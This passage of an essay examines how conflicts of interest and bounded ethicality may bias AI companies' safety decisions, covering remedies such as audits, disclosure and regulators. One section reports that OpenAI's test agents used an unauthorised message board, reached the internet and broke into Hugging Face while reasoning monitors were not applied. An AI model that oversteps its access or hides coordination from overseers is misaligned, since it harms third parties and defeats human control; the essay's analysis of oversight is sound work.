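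A reviewer's bias also does not show that any given decision was wrong, but it can make her approvals less reliable. Suppose that one new model in ten is too dangerous to release, and that an unbiased reviewer would approve 95 percent of the safe models and 10 percent of the dangerous ones. About 1.2 percent of the models she approved would be dangerous. If a reviewer biased by her shares in the company approved just as many of the safe models but 60 percent of the dangerous ones, that figure would rise to about 6.6 percent. More than nine in ten of her approvals would still be correct, so pointing to her shares would not refute any particular one. But each model she approved would be more than five times as likely to be dangerous as one approved by the unbiased reviewer.

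### Other explanations

People can also take unacceptable risks knowingly, as Walter did. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers on organisations call this the "amoral calculator" model. If the model is right, we would expect leaders to say different things in private and in public. For example, their internal risk estimates might be higher than the published ones, or they might try to hide bad results.

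Or the decision-makers may honestly disagree with their critics about the odds. In that case their estimates would not depend on their interests. They would judge a rival's model as they judge their own, and well-informed people with no stake would show a similar spread of opinion. The last prediction is hard to check because few such people exist.

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* offers a third explanation. It describes a hypothetical company that must either accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world or lose 20 percent of its market share for certain. Financially, the end of the world is no worse for the company than bankruptcy, and a 10 percent chance of losing everything is a smaller loss on average than losing about a fifth for certain. A company that followed its financial interests would therefore take the gamble, and it might do so even if every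 employee would reject it knowing the true risk. Without anyone planning it, the company could hire people who sincerely guess that the risk is far below 10 percent and replace anyone who objects, so that no employee achieves anything by objecting alone.

leogao's reply supports part of the story. It calls selective hiring "very real", because people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and many who care a lot leave under stress. leogao guesses that the vast majority of those who work there do not take the risk seriously. But leogao doubts that keeping information from staff explains much, and knows of only one person whom OpenAI arguably fired for acting on such worries.

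A survey could help distinguish selection from bounded ethicality. If selection is the cause, new employees should already be less worried on their first day than similar people who turned the job down, and their views should then stay roughly the same. If self-serving bias is the cause, their worry should fall after they join, perhaps faster as their shares gain value. The difference hardly matters to an outsider deciding whether to trust the company, because honest optimists can underestimate a danger as badly as people who have deceived themselves. The argument's conclusion could therefore be true even if its first premise is false.

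The fourth explanation is the normalization of deviance, Diane Vaughan's term for the way an organisation comes to treat a breach of safety norms as normal because no disaster has followed. She developed it from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen seals in the booster rockets erode on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies face the same four mechanisms that have led other organisations into disaster:

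- Production pressure shifts the burden of proof, so that people who urge caution must show that something is dangerous.
- Past success gives false assurance.
- The ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from people who could act on them, which Vaughan called structural secrecy.
- Independent oversight weakens. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and AI companies largely write and run the tests that are meant to constrain them.

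Barkett and colleagues do not use the term bounded ethicality, but their account resembles it because everyone involved can be sincere. The main difference is that, in their account, people's standards themselves change. An engineer who has gradually come to accept eroded seals is following her present standards and violating only her original ones.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the three famous disasters they chose can illustrate the mechanisms but cannot show how often organisations under the same pressures avoid disaster. They concede that they have no "smoking gun", and that AI companies are far more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. They add that the departures of safety researchers and the revisions of safety policies would look much the same if the companies were simply learning.

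To tell learning from drift, they propose tracking how companies revise their published safety policies. The changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but follow competitive events and loosen the rules if they are drifting. This would be worth doing, though a rival's powerful new model is both a competitive event and new information about what AI can do. An executive who knowingly loosened the rules to keep up would also leave the same record as one who drifted, so the test could provide evidence against learning but could not show whether the executive acted knowingly.

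### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several company decisions that made this easier. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on this evaluation. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI says it reduced safeguards to measure what its models could do. That is a good reason to remove filters that block a model's actions, but a weak reason to leave out a monitor that only alerts staff.

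OpenAI also had warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board and other agents reach the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board again, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal system. The security team rebuilt it, but the leaders in charge did not understand why the message board mattered. The evaluations resumed, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

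Outsiders have examined the agents more closely than OpenAI's decisions. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the agents at OpenAI's offices. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Much of the public account of how OpenAI's staff behaved therefore comes from OpenAI.

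California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

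If California proves that OpenAI's leaders knew the safeguards were inadequate, they will look as if they gambled knowingly, and the second condition for bounded ethicality, that people don't see what they are doing, will not be met. The May warning looks more like structural secrecy, because the people who saw it were not the ones who later handled the incident. The decision on 27 June is the best candidate for motivated blindness, but staff with no stake in the outcome could also have misread the alert. Better evidence would come from comparing how staff handled equally serious alerts when stopping a test was a minor setback and when it was a major one. If they stopped the tests only when the setback was minor, while sincerely believing that they applied the same rule to both, that would meet all three conditions. The lawsuit may reveal some of the records needed for this comparison.

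After the incident, OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it describes as significant cost. The slowdown followed new information about safety, which suggests that the company was learning. But a group of state attorneys general had written to OpenAI before it announced the slowdown, so it is hard to know what it would have done without outside scrutiny.

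### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's announcement of a training delay counts against any crude version of the argument in which a decision-maker's stake always determines the decision. On 30 November, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

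Lifland was less impressed by the delay itself. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects more from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. He estimates that if the company kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

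Amodei was describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, and the delay was meant to make one model safer, which Lifland's figure does not measure. The gap between six weeks and three days is therefore a poor measure of Amodei's self-flattery. The two men also disagree about the underlying risk. Amodei thinks the right choices can make it very small, while Lifland thinks this would probably take many years of slowdown. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. A belief that suits its holder deserves a better defence, but people also assert things they have honestly thought through.

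Chugh and Kern's model makes the less obvious prediction that leaders who feel proud of the delay will examine their next decision less carefully. The first chance to check is in January, when Anthropic plans to begin the training. Amodei has said that the company would wait longer if necessary. If Anthropic has written down what its security and alignment work must achieve first, misses those targets, and starts anyway after finding reasons to reinterpret them, while its leaders sincerely believe they have kept their word, it will have followed Hannah's pattern. If it misses its targets and waits, that would be evidence against the critics. If it never set any targets, even Amodei may be unable to tell which kind of decision he has made.

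## Responsibility and remedies

A company can set its targets before anyone knows whether a model will meet them, which matters for blame as well as for safety. People whose judgement goes wrong without their noticing may have a fair excuse for the decision itself, but they have a weaker excuse for making no arrangements beforehand.

### Blame

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A hiker, for example, has no duty to save a man who is already falling from a cliff. Kim, Monge and Strudler (2015) point out in *Bounded Ethicality and The Principle That "Ought" Implies "Can"* that bounded ethicality makes this principle a threat to business ethics. If auditors cannot judge a client's accounts without bias, it seems they have no duty to, and the same would apply to executives who judge their own models. Kim and colleagues call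 this the Radical Behavioral Challenge.

They answer that "can" refers to what an ideal person could do, someone who must obey the laws of nature but has none of our psychological weaknesses. Real auditors ought to audit fairly because such a person could.

Hasko von Kriegstein, in *The Radical Behavioral Challenge and Wide-Scope Obligations in Business*, objects that this lets us condemn the auditor without telling her what to do differently. He also imagines Adelaida, who finds a bomb that will go off in 30 seconds. A note tells her that the code to stop it is the square root of (3323344 + 363831)/147487. A perfect reasoner would see at once that the answer is 5, but Adelaida has no calculator and runs out of time. It would be absurd to say that she failed in her duty. An ideal person would also have no biases to guard against, so Kim and colleagues' principle implies that nobody could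 have a duty to set up safeguards against bias, although Kim and colleagues recommend such safeguards.

Von Kriegstein's solution is to read the auditor's duty as a conditional, "if you do an audit, do it fairly." Philosophers call this a wide-scope obligation, because the "ought" covers the whole conditional. An auditor can meet it by auditing fairly or by leaving the audit to someone else. An auditor who wants the job but doubts her fairness can arrange checks in advance to limit the effect of her bias.

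The equivalent rule for an AI company would be that if it releases a model, it must judge the model's risks fairly. Two weeks before her launch, Hannah may have been unable to see that she was treating good and bad results differently. But she had seen a rival do much the same thing months earlier, and she could have let someone else make decisions about repeated tests then. She could also have postponed the launch. I would blame her more for that omission than for her reasoning on the day.

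Someone who doesn't know that she is biased may see no reason to take precautions. Von Kriegstein replies that once research on bounded ethicality is widely available, people in the relevant jobs have a duty to learn about it. This is only a partial answer, because people tend to apply such research to everyone but themselves. His comparison with the Müller-Lyer illusion is more helpful. Two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you have measured them. It is therefore sensible to measure whenever length matters, whether or not you feel fooled. Precautions against bias can likewise apply to everyone in a certain position, so that nobody has to recognize her own bias first.

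People are also less helpless than the challenge implies, as von Kriegstein acknowledges. Even the auditors in Moore's experiment who thought they were working for the company usually rejected its accounts. A bias that makes fairness harder is a reason for leniency but rarely a full excuse.

### Training people

In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff proposes a remedy based on the character of the people who build AI. He argues that the many published lists of AI principles have little effect because breaking them has few consequences and because their writers ignored psychology. He wants developers and managers to cultivate justice, honesty, responsibility and care, and two further virtues that protect these from bounded ethicality. Prudence, in his sense, means recognising that one's own judgement is open to bias. Fortitude is the courage to act on one's convictions under pressure, as when an engineer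 insists on testing a risky product that her managers want to sell at once.

Hagendorff proposes that staff learn about biases, discuss invented cases with colleagues and commit publicly to particular standards, and that managers reduce time pressure and welcome outside criticism. He also suggests adopting ethics programmes some time before they take effect, because people support a demanding policy more readily when its burdens are not immediate.

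Fortitude might have helped Walter, who knew that he was doing wrong, but Hannah already had it. She lacked prudence, which is harder to teach. Hagendorff himself reports that ethics professors behave no better than other people, and that knowledge of ethics probably has no measurable influence on decisions. He did not test the measures he proposes, and some of the psychology behind them is doubtful, including the idea that self-control runs down with use, which Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) call controversial in *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts*.

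Davies and Roy-Stang review about twenty biases that could distort decisions about AI, with possible remedies. One is anchoring, in which the first number people hear pulls their later estimates toward it. Listing reasons why the number is irrelevant reduces anchoring, but knowing about the bias does not remove it. Davies and Roy-Stang found no remedy for people's tendency to overrate their self-control. Much of their evidence comes from laboratory studies, and they call for trials inside AI companies and government agencies.

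Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest*, a guide from an organisation that applies research to business ethics, recommends a similar exercise called "consider the opposite". Early in the process, you ask yourself what you would like to be true and then list reasons why it might be false. Babcock's mock lawsuits support this, since a similar exercise brought the two sides' guesses much closer together. The students did not need to believe they were biased. They did the exercise because the researchers told them to, and Hannah would probably need someone to require it of her too.

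### Fixing the procedure in advance

In *Blind Spots*, Bazerman and Tenbrunsel advise people to anticipate what they will want at the moment of decision and to commit in advance to what they think is right. Hannah committed to a limit, but her rule left her free to decide which results counted. If it had required exactly three runs and at least two passes, a dangerous model with a one-in-five chance of passing each run would have had about a 10 percent chance of approval (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³), instead of the earlier 49 percent. Someone else would also have to judge whether a test was flawed, preferably before seeing the score.

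*Principles for the AGI race*, by William Saunders, proposes broader rules for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a human can). Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years. He does not use the term bounded ethicality, but he wanted principles that would guide him even when he was biased or "subtly influenced by the people around" him.

He thinks that any decision that risks disaster should involve people without a conflict of interest. He worries about bias from devotion as well as from money, since people who have spent years building something and making it safe "can't be trusted to really think critically" about its dangers. He also asks for a written case that treats risks and benefits with equal rigour, reviewed by independent people. He ranks a safety argument that no outsider has examined as the second-weakest kind of evidence,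 just above a general feeling that the system is probably fine.

Saunders suggests that the benefits should exceed the risks by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold. Such a margin protects against limited bias. Someone who overestimates the benefits threefold and underestimates the risks threefold inflates the ratio ninefold, so a project that passes would still do slightly more good than harm. But the margin does not protect against someone who keeps revising her estimates until the ratio reaches ten.

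He also wants these decisions to rest on the broadest legitimate authority possible, ideally including the public and people in other countries. But a company that tries to answer to everyone will often be misunderstood, and it may respond by leaving all communication to its press office. A small, trusted group could follow a complicated argument and notice when it changed, and outsiders could check how the group worked. If the company chose the members, however, it would be like a client picking its own auditor.

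### Disclosure

The SEC's compromise in 2000 relied partly on disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. It involved 147 students and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Some students estimated the value of each jar after seeing it briefly from about three feet away, and were paid for accuracy. Others examined the jars closely and advised the estimators. When advisers also earned more if the estimators were accurate, they suggested $16.48 on average. When advisers earned more if the estimates were high and the estimators didn't know this, they suggested $20.16. When the estimators were told, the advisers suggested $24.16.

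The estimators discounted the advice more once they knew about the conflict, but not enough, and their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, and that they felt freer to exaggerate because they had given a warning.

People generally undervalued the jars, so some inflated advice happened to be closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people and real house prices, largely avoided this problem. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested an average of about $236,000 when their conflict of interest was hidden and $255,000 when it was disclosed.

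These experiments provide only limited evidence about bounded ethicality. In the coin experiment, advisers also gave private estimates and earned a bonus if these were accurate. Advisers whose conflict was disclosed valued the jars at about $17 in private but recommended $24, so most of the exaggeration was deliberate. Someone like Hannah would believe her own figures, so she would have no reason to inflate them further to make up for a warning.

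Disclosure would also fail to correct her, because neither she nor anyone else would know how far to adjust her judgement. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that laboratory experiments on disclosure have had conflicting results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

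Disclosure can still be useful. According to Ethical Systems, it may work better when the people receiving advice are experienced or can punish a biased adviser, and it may encourage advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. But while a patient who learns who paid for her doctor's trip to Hawaii can seek a second opinion, people whose hospital is attacked with the help of an AI model gain nothing from knowing that its maker's executives owned shares. Publishing the full record of safety tests would help more, because outsiders could see how many times a company had repeated the tests.

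### Auditors and dissenters

The best evidence for independent audits comes from an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, much as American companies choose and pay their accountants. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors became far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

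This remedy did not require the factory owners or the auditors to recognise a bias. But the researchers changed several things at once, and much of the false reporting was probably deliberate. A second inspector can also remeasure the smoke from a chimney, whereas experts disagree about how to measure the danger of an AI model. Random assignment of auditors would be difficult too, because few organisations can test the most advanced models, and many of their staff have worked for the companies or hope to. Still, paying auditors from a central fund could remove their fear of losing a client. A regulator could also set the scope of the audit, which in METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI depended on an agreement with the company.

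Employees who disagree can also notice what a chief executive misses. Saunders says that when OpenAI was drafting its rules for dangerous models, the first version did not say whether the company would release a model it had placed in its highest risk category. He and several others objected, and OpenAI committed not to release such a model unless it could reduce the risk. Dissent improved the policy in this case, though we have only his account.

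Saunders says that many or all of the people who spoke up have since left. He also says that OpenAI had threatened departing employees with losing shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company, and began to withdraw these terms only after they became public. Even an unbiased employee might stay quiet under such terms. Barkett and colleagues therefore want safety staff to be independent of the people responsible for launching products.

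Formal protection may not be enough, however. Von Kriegstein cites a review by Benjamin van Rooij and Adam Fine that found little evidence that ethics programmes, whistleblower protection or internal monitoring reduce corporate crime. Ethical Systems' *Bounded Ethicality* (2020) identifies a likely weakness in many programmes, which assume that good people will behave well once someone has explained the rules. Protected channels also need people willing to dissent, and the selective hiring that leogao describes at OpenAI would leave few of them.

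### Who can overrule a chief executive

Saunders expects the first AI catastrophe to be caused by someone who miscalculated the risk or didn't believe in it, not by someone who calculated it and went ahead. If he is right, the threat of being sued will help less than one might hope, since it works best on people who know they are taking a risk. A regulator with the power to stop a release can act even if the executive doesn't see the danger.

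The law gives regulators this power in some places. From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to make a company restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but it does not let the state block a release. Officials have their own reasons to be too lenient or too strict, but they don't normally own shares in the company whose model they are judging.

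Power over releases also fails to cover harm that occurs during testing. The agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, so a regulator who judged only finished products would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

When Saunders worked at OpenAI, a safety group advised on releases, but the chief executive could override it. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure on conditions that included a stronger safety committee. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. This makes it a real check on a chief executive who sees no problem. But the foundation received about a quarter of the company's shares, so the committee's members help run a charity whose wealth depends on OpenAI's success.

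Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gained the right to choose most of the company's directors. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, so they have less reason to favour a launch, but choosing directors is a slow way to stop one.

Even a board with clear authority may be unable to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, many of whom held shares they expected to sell in a planned deal. Within a week, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.
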